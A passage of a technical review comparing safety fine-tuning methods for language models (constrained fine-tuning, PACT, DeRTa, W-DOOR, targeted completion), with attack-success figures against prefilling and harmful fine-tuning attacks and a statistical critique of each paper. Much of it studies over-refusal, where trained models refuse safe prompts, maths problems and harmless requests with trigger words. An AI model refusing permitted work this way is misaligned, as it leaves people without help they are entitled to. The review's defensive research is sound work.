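| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 (sentiment) | 87.2 / 7.0% | 95.9 / 95.0% | 92.3 / 45.5% | 92.8 / 20.5% |
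| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News (topics) | 83.2 / 7.0% | 89.9 / 95.0% | 89.3 / 45.5% | 89.1 / 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.4 / 9.5% | 75.6 / 87.0% | 77.6 / 78.5% | 75.8 / 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 42.8 / 16.0% | 46.4 / 77.0% | 43.7 / 34.5% | 44.2 / 4.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 73.5 / 0.0% | 75.7 / 86.0% | 78.6 / 42.5% | 79.8 / 14.5% |

PACT had lower attack success than constrained fine-tuning in all six rows and higher accuracy in four. The widest gap is on Qwen2.5-7B and GSM8K, where constrained fine-tuning erased the entire 25-point accuracy gain from standard fine-tuning and still left attack success at 80%. Both results are far worse than any it had on Llama-2. The baseline results come from the PACT paper, which lists neither β values nor a warmup for constrained fine-tuning, so the configuration may explain some of the failure. On Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, standard fine-tuning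 added only about two points, so neither method had much gain to lose.

PACT looks less attractive on harmless data. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on AG News with no harmful examples, standard fine-tuning scored 90.9, constrained fine-tuning 90.2 and PACT 88.6. PACT gave up 30% of the gain from standard fine-tuning, while constrained fine-tuning gave up 9%. HarmBench attack success was 8.0%, 7.5% and 6.0% respectively, against 7.0% for the original model. A customer with harmless data would therefore lose more task performance with PACT than with the position weights of constrained fine-tuning, and would get almost no extra safety in return.

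### Evidence from newer models

The same experiments include one comparison of position weights with a uniform penalty on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. On AG News with 10% harmful data, the model reached 89.3% accuracy both with constrained fine-tuning and with a KL penalty on the full vocabulary at every position. Because accuracy is equal, the safety figures can be compared directly.

| Constraint (Qwen2.5-7B, AG News, 10% harmful data) | Accuracy | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
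|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary, every position | 89.3 | 73.0% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Position-weighted (constrained fine-tuning) | 89.3 | 45.5% | 20.0% | 16.9% |
| 50 safety tokens, unweighted | 88.5 | 69.0% | 28.0% | 25.9% |
| 50 safety tokens, weighted | 89.2 | 51.5% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Weighted, with the no-prompt reference | 88.7 | 10.5% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Full PACT, with the fade by position | 89.1 | 13.5% | 9.0% | 5.8% |

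Position weighting was safer than the uniform penalty on all three tests, which is consistent with the Llama-2 result. This support is limited because the two methods use different loss functions and the uniform penalty is reported at only one strength. AG News is also a poor task for this comparison because its answers are topic labels, presumably only a word or two long, so a constraint on the first five tokens covers the entire answer.

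The table also changes the explanation for PACT's success. Most of its advantage came from the no-prompt reference, which a position-weighted constraint could presumably use as well. Choosing and weighting the refusal words did slightly worse than position weighting on every safety test, at nearly the same accuracy. Fading the constraint by position raised attack success on two of the three tests.

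The choice of which tokens to constrain may not matter much. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, penalise changes in the raw scores of a few refusal tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", at every position. Attack success fell from 16.7% to about 3%, while the loss on held-out task data rose only from 0.79 to 0.80. On commonsense questions, in the setting where ordinary fine-tuning was stable, average accuracy was 67.8% with the penalty and 66.8% without. But penalising changes in the scores of randomly chosen tokens also improved safety on Llama-2, and Bach and Tran are unsure why. The penalty may work partly by keeping the whole model near its starting point. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, boosting random tokens while the model wrote its answers had almost no effect, whereas boosting the chosen 50 cut attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%. This shows that the chosen tokens can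 trigger refusals, but not that training has to protect them in particular.

A uniform constraint can also hinder learning on newer models, at least for some tasks. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found that one KL penalty across all tokens prevented emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. But the penalty also hindered learning on OpSwap, a harmless synthetic arithmetic task that requires the model to depart from its usual behaviour. Mixing in selected ordinary examples gave better results. Their explanation is that the penalty hinders learning more when a task takes the model further from its usual behaviour, which only partly fits the Llama-2 figures. SQL scores rose from 14.9 to 92.6 even with β = 2 on every token, possibly because the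 model already knew SQL and mainly had to stop adding conversational text around its queries.

None of these papers repeats the sweep of β values on a newer model, so the size of the advantage on newer models is unknown. Protecting the opening may also not be enough. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct after harmful fine-tuning and found that the model could produce a harmful continuation even when it had a strong initial preference for refusing. The paper's defence trains on the complete refusal as well as on the initial decision.

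A constraint can also depend on what the training data contains. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), a separate safety classifier reads each training answer chunk by chunk and gives the text so far a safety score V between 0 and 1. The loss for each token in the chunk is V times the ordinary loss plus (1 − V) times a KL penalty. The score stayed near 1 throughout GSM8K's training answers, so the penalty almost vanishes there, and a customer fine-tuning on maths should lose very little. Like the adaptive penalty of Goel and colleagues, this method depends on recognising harmful data, and classifiers miss some of it. Llama Guard 3, one of the classifiers tested in *Shape it Up!*, judged 18% of a dataset containing only harmful examples to be safe. A fixed limit on the opening tokens needs no classifier, so it avoids this weakness.

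## Benchmark losses from training refusal at later positions

Constrained fine-tuning preserves refusals that a model already gives. A developer can also train the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer that it would otherwise continue. This training happens before any customer fine-tunes the model, so a loss of ability would affect every user.

### Safety recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built their safety recovery examples from 256 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote a refusal for each one, and a copy of the model without its safeguards wrote a harmful answer. In training, the refusal follows the first k tokens of the harmful answer. In half of the examples, k is 0, which makes them ordinary refusal examples. In the other half, k is a random number from 1 to 100, so each of those values gets 0.5% of the examples.

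The loss has no explicit multiplier, but this sampling weights positions all the same. Averaged over the random draws, the loss for an instruction x with harmful answer h and refusal r is

L = 0.5 · [−log p(r | x)] + 0.005 · Σ_k [−log p(r | x, h_≤k)], with k running from 1 to 100

A refusal at the start has 100 times the weight of a refusal after exactly 37 harmful tokens, and a refusal after 101 tokens has no weight. Ordinary safety tuning puts all the weight on the start. Equal weights would give each of the 101 starting points about 1%.

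Safety data makes up a fifth of the training mixture (α = 0.2), with 16 safety examples and 64 benign ones in each batch. Only half of the safety examples, or 10% of all examples, begin with harmful text. Over ten passes through the 256 instructions, each length of harmful text appears about 13 times. That was enough to cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 42–57% to 3–5%, depending on the number of harmful tokens supplied.

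The model's AlpacaEval win rate fell 2.3 points, from 51.8% to 49.5%, a drop that Qi and colleagues call marginal. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so the standard error of the difference between the two win rates is about 2.5 points if their errors are independent. The drop could easily be due to chance, but a true loss of seven points would also fit the data.

The extra training did not make the model harder to fine-tune. After standard fine-tuning without warmup, it scored 52.4 on SAMSum, 99.0 on SQL and 42.0 on GSM8K, all within a point of the original chat model's results. Attack success after fine-tuning on SAMSum was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model. On this model, safety recovery examples gave much of the protection that constrained fine-tuning gives on harmless data, without its four-point loss in maths.

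### What the benign anchor data does

The 64 benign examples in each batch use instructions from Alpaca, but Qi and colleagues replaced the dataset's answers with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat itself. This choice matters. If the answers are samples from the original model p₀, the average loss on them is

H(p₀) + KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where H(p₀) is the entropy of the original model's answers, a constant. The loss is lowest when the trained model p equals p₀, so the anchor acts as a KL penalty on benign requests and exerts almost no pull until the safety examples start to move the model. The match is only approximate, because their default sampling settings draw from the likeliest tokens that together cover 60% of the probability, which makes the answers more predictable than the model's full range.

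An anchor made from another source's answers still discourages the model from refusing everything, but it also trains the model to answer like that source. If the source is weaker than the model, scores can fall for reasons unrelated to refusals.

Anchor data also protects performance best on the kind of request it contains. AlpacaEval consists of open-ended instructions much like Alpaca's, so Qi and colleagues measured helpfulness on the requests that the anchor protects best. They report no other general benchmark for the model before fine-tuning.

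### A refusal term at every position

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, argue that one switch from harmful text to refusal per example is too little practice. Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), keeps the recovery examples, with k drawn at random from zero up to the full length of the harmful answer, and adds an every-position refusal loss:

−Σ_t log p("Sorry" | x, h_<t), with t running over every position of the harmful answer

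For a harmful answer of 300 tokens, this sum has 300 terms. The first rewards "Sorry" as the opening word, the second rewards it after one harmful token, and the last rewards it after 299. The extra computation is small because a language model predicts the next token at every position in a single pass over the text. As in the recovery examples, the harmful tokens serve only as context.

The number of terms makes this a strong signal. If the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 at every position, the 300 terms add up to a penalty of about 1,380, while a single recovery example contributes about 4.6 for its one decision to refuse. The terms all have equal weight, but longer harmful answers contribute more of them. (This follows the loss as Yuan and colleagues write it. Averaging over tokens in the code would shrink the numbers.)

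Yuan and colleagues list a 95% dropout rate for the "Sorry" token for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which they trained in full. This presumably means that they skipped 95% of the terms at random during training, which would leave about 15 of the 300. The dropout rate is zero for Mistral 8×7B and LLaMA3-70B, which they trained with LoRA.

### DeRTa's benchmark scores

The main experiments start from raw pretrained models, so the position scheme is part of the models' first instruction tuning. The training data consists of 60,000 benign examples from Evol-Instruct, a public instruction dataset, and 3,000 harmful instructions, each with a safe and a harmful answer. The baseline is ordinary safety tuning on the same benign data. Yuan and colleagues gave it 6,000 safety examples because each DeRTa example contains two answers.

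Each cell gives the baseline's score, then DeRTa's. In the last row, the baseline is Meta's finished model with no further tuning. Attack success is the average over six attacks, one of which differs between the small and large models.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.4 → 20.4 | 40.2 → 41.8 | 80.7 → 78.7 | 54.3% → 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.8 → 46.4 | 49.0 → 50.4 | 88.3 → 88.7 | 53.1% → 8.3% |
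| Mistral 8×7B | 55.0 → 55.8 | 63.0 → 63.6 | 92.0 → 91.7 | 77.1% → 12.6% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 78.6 → 77.6 | 70.2 → 70.4 | 97.0 → 96.3 | 70.6% → 8.8% |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 91.6 → 89.0 | 78.4 → 77.6 | 97.8 → 94.3 | 34.9% → 2.2% |

For Mistral 8×7B, Yuan and colleagues report that average attack success fell from 79.1% to 8.7%, but these figures match the paper's detailed results only if CodeAttack, one of the six attacks, is left out. CodeAttack still succeeded against DeRTa 32.0% of the time. Average helpfulness barely changes on the two large base models, going from 70.0 to 70.3 on Mistral 8×7B and from 81.9 to 81.4 on LLaMA3-70B. The instruction-tuned model, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, scores lower on all three benchmarks, with the largest drop on AlpacaEval.

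The paper mentions 500 examples from the three benchmarks without making clear whether that is the total or the number from each. Every GSM8K and MMLU score in it is a multiple of 0.2, which is what 500 questions per benchmark would give. The AlpacaEval scores fit 500 as well, if a tie counts as half a win. With n questions and scores p₁ and p₂ written as fractions, the standard error of the difference is

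√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

On GSM8K, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct drops by 2.6 points, or 13 questions. The standard error is 1.9 points, so the drop is not clearly more than chance. On AlpacaEval the drop is 3.5 points, nearly three times the standard error of 1.2. It is the only one of the table's 15 benchmark differences to exceed twice its standard error. One such result among 15 comparisons is not very surprising, though this one is well above that threshold.

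The formula treats the two models' errors as independent, which probably overstates the uncertainty, because both models answered the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones. If they disagreed on fewer than about 44 of the 500 GSM8K questions, the 13-question drop would be statistically significant too, but Yuan and colleagues don't report that count. They could have used all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, where a 2.6-point drop would exceed twice its standard error even by this formula.

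The small changes on the raw models are no more certain. The standard error of the change in average helpfulness is about 1.4 points for LLaMA3-70B and 1.6 for Mistral 8×7B, so either model could have a real loss of up to about three points. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

AlpacaEval has little room to show differences at this level, since LLaMA3-70B-Instruct won almost every comparison before the extra training. The share of comparisons it failed to win rose from 2.2% to 5.7% after the training. The loss might have been larger against a stronger reference model.

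Yuan and colleagues' ablations on LLaMA3-70B don't show which part of the training causes any drop in benchmark scores, because they reported only attack success. They tested recovery examples alone, the every-position refusal loss alone, and the two together. The every-position loss accounted for most of the safety gain. Across the four attacks that need no access to the model's internals, the average success rate was 63.6% with ordinary safety tuning, 55.8% with recovery examples, 17.6% with the every-position loss, and 11.8% with both.

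### The cost that the benchmarks missed

DeRTa's largest measured drawback is over-refusal. On XSTest, the raw LLaMA3-70B refused 18.8% of safe prompts after ordinary safety tuning and 64.0% after DeRTa. If those rates refer to the 250 safe prompts, the standard error of the difference is about four points, so the 45-point increase is too large to be noise. The same model's average helpfulness fell by half a point. Yuan and colleagues describe their method as improving safety without compromising helpfulness, but they base this on three benchmarks that contain few requests resembling harmful ones. They do list over-refusal among the paper's limitations.

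The remedy was to add 200 XSTest prompts to the training data and test on the rest. Refusals fell to 18.0%, and average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The evidence that this fix works is thin. XSTest's safe prompts follow a small number of patterns, such as asking how to "kill" a computer program, so the training prompts closely resemble the test prompts. If all 200 came from the 250 safe prompts, only 50 remained for testing, and 18.0% would mean nine refusals, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 31%.

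The comparison with ordinary safety tuning is also uneven. The 18.8% comes from a model trained without XSTest prompts, and adding the same 200 examples might have brought its refusal rate well below 18%. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, and they give no benchmark scores for the repaired model. They also did not measure how often DeRTa breaks off a harmless answer partway, which is the failure one would most expect from a model trained to apologise at every position.

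### Penalising undertrained tokens

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the published version of their paper on weak late-position gradients, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues propose a training method called targeted completion. It is meant to finish the learning that they think safety training leaves undone. They look for base-favored tokens, their term for tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does.

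1. At each position of a harmful answer, the method subtracts the aligned model's raw score for every vocabulary token from the base model's and selects the 100 tokens with the largest differences.
2. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squares of the trained model's own scores for those tokens.
3. It builds a teacher by multiplying the aligned model's scores by 1.2 and subtracting 0.2 times the base model's. This exaggerates whatever alignment changed. A token that scores 5 in the aligned model and 4 in the base model scores 5.2 in the teacher.
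4. The trained model learns to match the teacher's probabilities while also lowering the penalty.

The penalty covers every position of a harmful answer but does not give later ones extra weight. A further factor strengthens it where there are more base-favored tokens. In the paper's measurements, that was at the opening, with about 45 such tokens in the first three positions and about 35 from position 15 onwards.

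Bach and colleagues used LoRA to train four finished chat models on 330 harmful instructions with answers and 5,000 maths problems from the GSM8K training set as benign anchor data. The averages below cover MMLU, ARC-Challenge, BoolQ, HellaSwag and Winogrande.

| Model | Average score | Largest drop on one benchmark | Prefilling attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 58.8 → 58.5 | 1.2 | 23.0% → 0.5% |
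| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 → 67.5 | 0.1 | 90.1% → 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.6 → 68.5 | 0.9 | 85.9% → 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 68.1 → 67.7 | 0.6 | 96.1% → 16.4% |

Bach and colleagues found almost no benchmark loss, even though they started from finished chat models, which Yuan and colleagues did not. The largest drop, on ARC-Challenge, is smaller than its standard error of about two points. These are the best benchmark results for any method that trains refusal at later positions, and they include newer models than the other papers used.

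However, all five benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they would not detect changes in the layout or length of ordinary answers. A penalty on base-favored tokens could cause such changes, because the most common of these were the end-of-text token, line breaks, brackets and quotation marks. The training results also include no over-refusal test or open-ended test like AlpacaEval.

Bach and colleagues also used the method to repair models after fine-tuning on Dolly, a general instruction dataset. The repair cut the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers from 21–26% to 1% or less. It raised evaluation loss, presumably measured on the fine-tuning task, by 0.1 on each of the three models. Fine-tuning had lowered that loss by 0.7 on Llama-3.1-8B, 2.4 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 1.4 on Llama-2-7B, so the repair undid roughly 4% to 14% of the improvement, though these percentages are imprecise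 because the losses are rounded to one decimal. GSM8K scores rose on all three models, by as much as 13 points on Qwen-2.5-7B, but the repair trains on GSM8K problems, so the higher scores are not independent evidence that the models kept their abilities.

The paper's most striking safety figure, a fall in attack success from 47.5% to 0.2%, comes from changing how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chooses tokens, not from training it. The method runs the aligned and base models side by side and, at each token, subtracts a penalty from the scores of tokens the base model favors. The attack in that test supplied only four tokens of a harmful answer, whereas the training results above come from a stronger version that supplied the whole prepared opening.

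The two methods also affect benchmark scores differently. The decoding-time procedure lowered MMLU from 68.0 to 66.8 and ToxiGen, a test of recognising hateful text, from 53.3 to 48.6, while the other seven benchmarks moved by less than a point. Training raised MMLU on the same model by 0.9 points. The 0.2% attack success rate comes from the decoding-time procedure, so quoting it next to the training method's benchmark scores would combine results from two different setups.

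### Position scheme or further tuning

The drops on finished models have two possible causes. Training a model to refuse at later positions may itself interfere with ordinary answers, or further training on a smaller and cruder dataset may make any finished model worse. Qi and colleagues had no access to Meta's alignment data, so they trained a finished model further on their own examples, an approach they call inherently suboptimal.

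Four models trained from the same starting point, for the same number of steps, would separate the causes:

| Further training on the finished model | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| Benign data only | The cost of further tuning |
| Benign data and ordinary refusals | The cost of more safety data |
| Benign data and refusals at varied positions | The cost of the position scheme |

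None of the three papers reports general benchmark scores for the two middle rows on a finished model, though these would have been easy to add. Qi and colleagues needed only to set k to zero in every example, and Yuan and colleagues could have applied their ordinary safety-tuning recipe to LLaMA3-70B-Instruct. The equivalent for targeted completion would be to keep the maths problems, drop the penalty and use the aligned model alone as the teacher.

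*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* offers indirect evidence that further tuning caused most of the finished model's 3.5-point loss on AlpacaEval. On the paper's four raw models, where the baseline and DeRTa went through the same benign training, scores changed by −2.0, +0.4, −0.3 and −0.7 points, an average loss of under one point. LLaMA3-70B scored 78.6 on GSM8K after ordinary tuning on Evol-Instruct, the benign data, and 91.6 after Meta's own tuning, so training the finished model on Evol-Instruct may have pulled it towards the weaker version. Qi and colleagues avoided this by using the model's own answers, and Bach and colleagues by building the teacher mostly from the aligned model, and both saw smaller drops.

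The case isn't settled. A finished model has more polished behaviour to lose, so the every-position refusal loss might harm it in ways it can't harm a raw model. LLaMA3-70B-Instruct lost 3.5 points and the raw LLaMA3-70B lost 0.7, but that difference is also only about 1.7 standard errors. A better experiment would include the missing rows and use a larger test. Reliably detecting a two-point change in a win rate near 50% takes about 10,000 prompts per model if the errors are independent, and AlpacaEval has 805.

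## Extra weight on refusal words, and refusals after harmless openings

DeRTa trains a model to produce one word, "Sorry", at every position of a harmful answer. W-DOOR, a 2025 method from Zhao and colleagues, trains on whole refusals and gives more weight to the words that contribute most to refusing. Zhao and colleagues also tested DOOR, the same method without token weights, so their results come closer than most to isolating the weights' effect on helpfulness.

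### How the token weights work

DOOR has two objectives. The first is to train the model to refuse, using safety recovery examples that place a refusal r after the first k tokens of a harmful answer h. The second is unlearning, which lowers the probability of the harmful answer. DPO combines both objectives in a single loss, which Zhao and colleagues consider a poor way to teach refusal.

W-DOOR keeps both objectives and puts a weight on each token of the refusal, so that the refusal loss becomes

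−Σ_t w_t · log p(r_t | x, h_≤k, r_<t), with w_t = (p_safe / p_ref)^(1/τ)

p_ref is the probability that the reference model gives the refusal token r_t, and p_safe is the probability that a safer model gives it in the same context. The safer model serves only to set the weights. A token gets extra weight if the safer model is much more likely than the reference model to produce it at that point.

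Suppose τ = 5 and the next word of the refusal is "cannot", which has a probability of 0.02 under the reference model and 0.64 under the safer model. The ratio is 32, and the fifth root of 32 is 2, so "cannot" gets a weight of 2. If the model in training also starts at 0.02, the penalty for this word rises from 3.9 to 7.8. A word that is equally likely under both models keeps a weight of 1, and a word that is 32 times less likely under the safer model gets 0.5. A larger τ brings the weights closer to 1. At τ = 1 the weight on "cannot" would be 32, while at τ = 5 even a ratio of 1,000 gives a weight of only about 4. At a very large τ, every weight would be close to 1 and W-DOOR would be nearly the same as DOOR.

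Position affects the weighting only indirectly. The critical words that Zhao and colleagues found include transitions such as "However", so the extra weight tends to fall at the point where an answer turns into a refusal, whether that comes early or late in the response.

As written, W-DOOR does not require its weights to average 1. Most words in a refusal are probably more likely under the safer model, so the refusal loss probably counts for more in W-DOOR than in DOOR. Any difference between the two may come partly from this general emphasis on refusing, which is similar to raising α. A DOOR run with its refusal loss multiplied by W-DOOR's average weight would separate this effect from the effect of weighting some words more than others.

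### A small gain on HellaSwag and a higher refusal rate

| Model | HellaSwag, DOOR | HellaSwag, W-DOOR | XSTest refusal rate, DOOR | XSTest refusal rate, W-DOOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.565 | 0.573 | 0.407 | 0.440 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.407 | 0.440 |

The HellaSwag results show no sign that the token weights damage general ability. The validation set has about 10,000 questions, so the standard error of each difference is about 0.7 points if the models' errors are independent. The 0.8-point gain on Llama barely exceeds one standard error, and the 0.3-point difference on Gemma is well within it. Zhao and colleagues also report that the weights made the models more robust to attacks.

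The refusal rate went up by 3.3 points on both models. The original Llama-3-8B had a rate of 0.409, so DOOR barely changed the rate and the whole increase came with the token weights. Whether this is an increase in over-refusal depends on which prompts Zhao and colleagues counted.

### What the XSTest rate counts

Their appendix describes the test as 350 safe queries, but XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *XSTest* (2023), which introduced the test, created each unsafe prompt by lightly editing a safe one.

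The published rates are better evidence of how many prompts were used than the description is. A rate measured on 250 prompts has to be a whole number divided by 250. Of the ten distinct XSTest rates in the results table of Zhao and colleagues, five are impossible with 250 prompts and seven are impossible with 350. All ten fit 450, the full set of safe and unsafe prompts. For example, 0.407 is 183 refusals and 0.440 is 198. A random three-decimal number has about a 45% chance of fitting 450, so all ten would fit by luck about once in 3,000 tries.

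If the rate covers all 450 prompts, it counts correct refusals as well as over-refusals. A model that refused every unsafe prompt and no safe one would score 200/450, or 0.444. W-DOOR's 0.440 corresponds to 198 refusals, two fewer. All 198 might be correct, or dozens might be refusals of safe prompts while the model answered dozens of unsafe ones.

The 15 extra refusals are just as ambiguous. DOOR refused 183 prompts in total, so it must have answered at least 17 of the unsafe ones. W-DOOR might have refused 15 of those. If all 15 were safe prompts instead, over-refusal rose by six percentage points. The increase is no larger than its standard error if the errors are independent, and it would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than 59 prompts.

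The Gemma result adds little, because its two rates match Llama's to three decimals even though the models differ in size and maker. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error, and in either case I'd be wary of calling the result a replication.

The same count would explain the high rate of the original Llama-3-8B, where 0.409 means 184 refusals. If, say, 170 of those were of unsafe prompts, the model refused only 14 of the 250 safe ones, or about 6%. That would remove most of the apparent gap with Llama-3-70b.

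### The harmless-prefix conjecture

Zhao and colleagues treat the rate as over-refusal and conjecture that it comes from how their training cuts harmful answers at random points. An early cut may leave only a harmless opening like "Sure, here is a guide", yet the example still trains the model to refuse right after it. The model might learn to treat such openings as a cue to refuse, and do the same on ordinary requests.

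But the request in such an example is still harmful, so refusing is correct, and a model that attends to the request learns nothing false. The mistake occurs only if the model relies more on the opening than on the request.

Benign anchor data works against refusals after harmless openings. In the training mixture of Qi and colleagues, about 1% of examples switched from a harmful answer to a refusal within the first ten tokens, while 80% were benign. If both kinds of answer opened in similar ways, about 80 would continue for every one that turned into a refusal, so a model relying on the opening alone should learn to continue. The ratio would be less favourable if the harmful answers had a recognisable style, which is possible because a different model wrote them.

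The conjecture also doesn't directly explain refusals of safe questions that start with the first word, because the model hasn't yet written an opening that could act as a cue. Those refusals must come from something in the request or from a general shift towards refusing. A harmless prefix could directly cause only refusals that begin after the model has started to answer, and an XSTest rate doesn't show where a refusal began.

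A direct test, which nobody seems to have published, would train two models on the same harmful answers, cutting them at random points for one model and only after the text has turned harmful for the other. Both models would then respond to safe requests, once from scratch and once from a supplied harmless opening. If the conjecture is right, the supplied opening should raise refusals mainly in the model trained with random cuts. The cut answers would need to be matched in length across the two models, since later cuts also leave longer contexts.

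### What happens when refusals open differently

The closest evidence comes from *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), which varied the wording of refusals in the training data. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests. Most refusals in such data have a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim moved, removed or replaced the statement and kept the rest as close to the original as they could.

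They scored the safe XSTest prompts separately, using a judge model that counted partial refusals as refusals. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that Llama answered on another test, MaliciousInstruct.

| Refusals in the training data | Safe prompts answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe prompts answered, Mistral-7B | Harmful requests answered, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reason | 39% | 49% | 2% |
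| Statement in the middle of the reason | 58% | 57% | 3% |
| Statement after the reason | 60% | 60% | 4% |
| Statement only | 48% | 56% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% | 6% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | – | 4% |

The polite opening in the last row contains no refusal and nothing about safety, yet the model answered only 44% of the safe prompts, compared with 71% when the same reasons had no fixed opening. With 250 prompts, that gap is about six standard errors. The model answered 39% with the stock refusal, and the difference between that and 44% could easily be chance. So a model can learn to associate a harmless opening with refusing, which had seemed the most doubtful part of the conjecture.

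The experiment doesn't confirm the rest of it. Kim and Kim trained the model to write the polite phrase, apparently only in its responses to harmful requests. When a prompt contains a risky-looking word, the model could write the phrase and then continue into a refusal because it learned that sequence in training. In W-DOOR, the harmless prefix is part of the harmful answer. The refusal loss uses the prefix only as input, and the unlearning objective makes the model less likely to write it.

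The same results give a separate reason to expect W-DOOR to make models less helpful. Its weights favour words such as "cannot", and false refusals were most common when a stock statement containing such words came first. This evidence is only suggestive, because removing words from the data is different from changing their weight. Kim and Kim also found that reasons naming the danger in the particular request worked better than general ones. Llama answered 80% of safe prompts with the specific reasons and 66% with the general ones. Extra weight might therefore do less harm on words that name the danger than on words that announce the refusal.

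Removing the stock statement had no clear effect on general ability. The average over six benchmarks went from 54.1 to 53.3 on Llama and from 47.1 to 47.7 on Mistral. Scores on one of the six, MMLU, changed much more, falling 5.8 points on Llama and rising 4.3 on Mistral.

### Harmless cues in the request

Kim and Kim also tied refusals to single words. They started from the data with reasons only and, for each of five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot"), added the stock statement to the examples whose request contained that word, about 51 of the 256. They then gave each of the five resulting models 50 safe requests for every word.

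Fifty-one examples were enough to make each model answer fewer safe requests containing the word it was trained on than the other four models did. The gap ranged from 6 percentage points for "money" to about 16 for "shoot". The "money" model's answer rate fell from 60% to 36%, but most of that drop also occurred in the models trained on other words, which fell to 42%.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, from March 2026, finds the same thing with whole requests. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the entire request with a refusal, so these parts, which the paper calls refusal triggers, can start to cause refusals too. The paper measures the effect by having GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to keep the harmless parts and drop the harmful intent, then giving the rewritten requests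 to the trained model.

After ordinary safety tuning with no benign data, an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B refused all of these harmless requests, up from 3.6% before tuning. With benign data and α = 0.2, it still refused 71%. The rate was 45% when GPT-4o reworded the requests loosely enough to lose some of the original details. These requests are rewritten from training requests, so they show the problem at its worst.

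The paper also tested prefilled safety tuning, which puts a short agreeable opening before each refusal, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. At α = 0.2, the model refused 67% of the rewritten requests, up from a baseline of 22%. This rate is lower than the other method's, but the two methods ran on different models, so the difference doesn't show that the opening helped. The increase shows that refusal triggers can still affect a model trained on safety data in the style of recovery examples.

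### Benign data with the same cues

The proposed remedy is to use the rewritten requests, each with a helpful answer, as the benign anchor data. The same harmless cues are then followed by refusals in some training examples and answers in others, so the model has to learn what else distinguishes the two cases. The table gives results for prefilled tuning on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using either about 22,000 general Alpaca examples or 248 matched examples as the benign data. The last two rows show attack success rates under prefilling, and the others show refusals of harmless requests.

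| Test | Original model | Alpaca data | Matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala (general requests) | 7.8% | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.2% | 51.2% | 1.0% |
| SQL questions | 0.3% | 10.2% | 3.4% |
| JailbreakBench, benign prompts | 56% | 92% | 39% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 4.9% | 99.9% | 55.3% |
| HEx-PHI, attack success | 62.4% | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| SORRY-Bench, attack success | 47.6% | 18.2% | 25.1% |

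Matched data cut refusals on all five harmless tests but somewhat raised attack success. How closely the data matched made a large difference. In the runs on uncensored Llama-3, the closest rewrites led to 21% refusals on Koala and 8.0% attack success on SORRY-Bench, compared with 60% and 4.2% for the loosest.

The paper's claim that the method brings refusals below their original level is wrong for most of its results. The table shows such a drop only for JailbreakBench's benign prompts, and more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts were still refused.

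The Alpaca baseline also looks unusually weak, since it refuses half of all school maths problems. The same model kept an AlpacaEval win rate of 49.5% under a similar recipe from Qi and colleagues, which used the model's own answers as the anchor. That win rate would be hard to reach while refusing so often. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen and Llama models on 20,000 Alpaca examples combined with 1,000 refusals. Refusals of safe prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%, which is bad but far below 99.9%. The advantage of matched data would probably be smaller against a well-tuned anchor.

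If harmless prefixes do teach a false cue, the remedy would be to train on examples where the same openings are followed by full answers to harmless requests.

### Why correct examples may not be enough

Matched data works by showing the model the right answer to a look-alike request, meaning a harmless one that resembles a harmful one. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, ask why models still refuse such requests after training on correct answers to them. For a look-alike request x, they define the refusal margin

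m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x)

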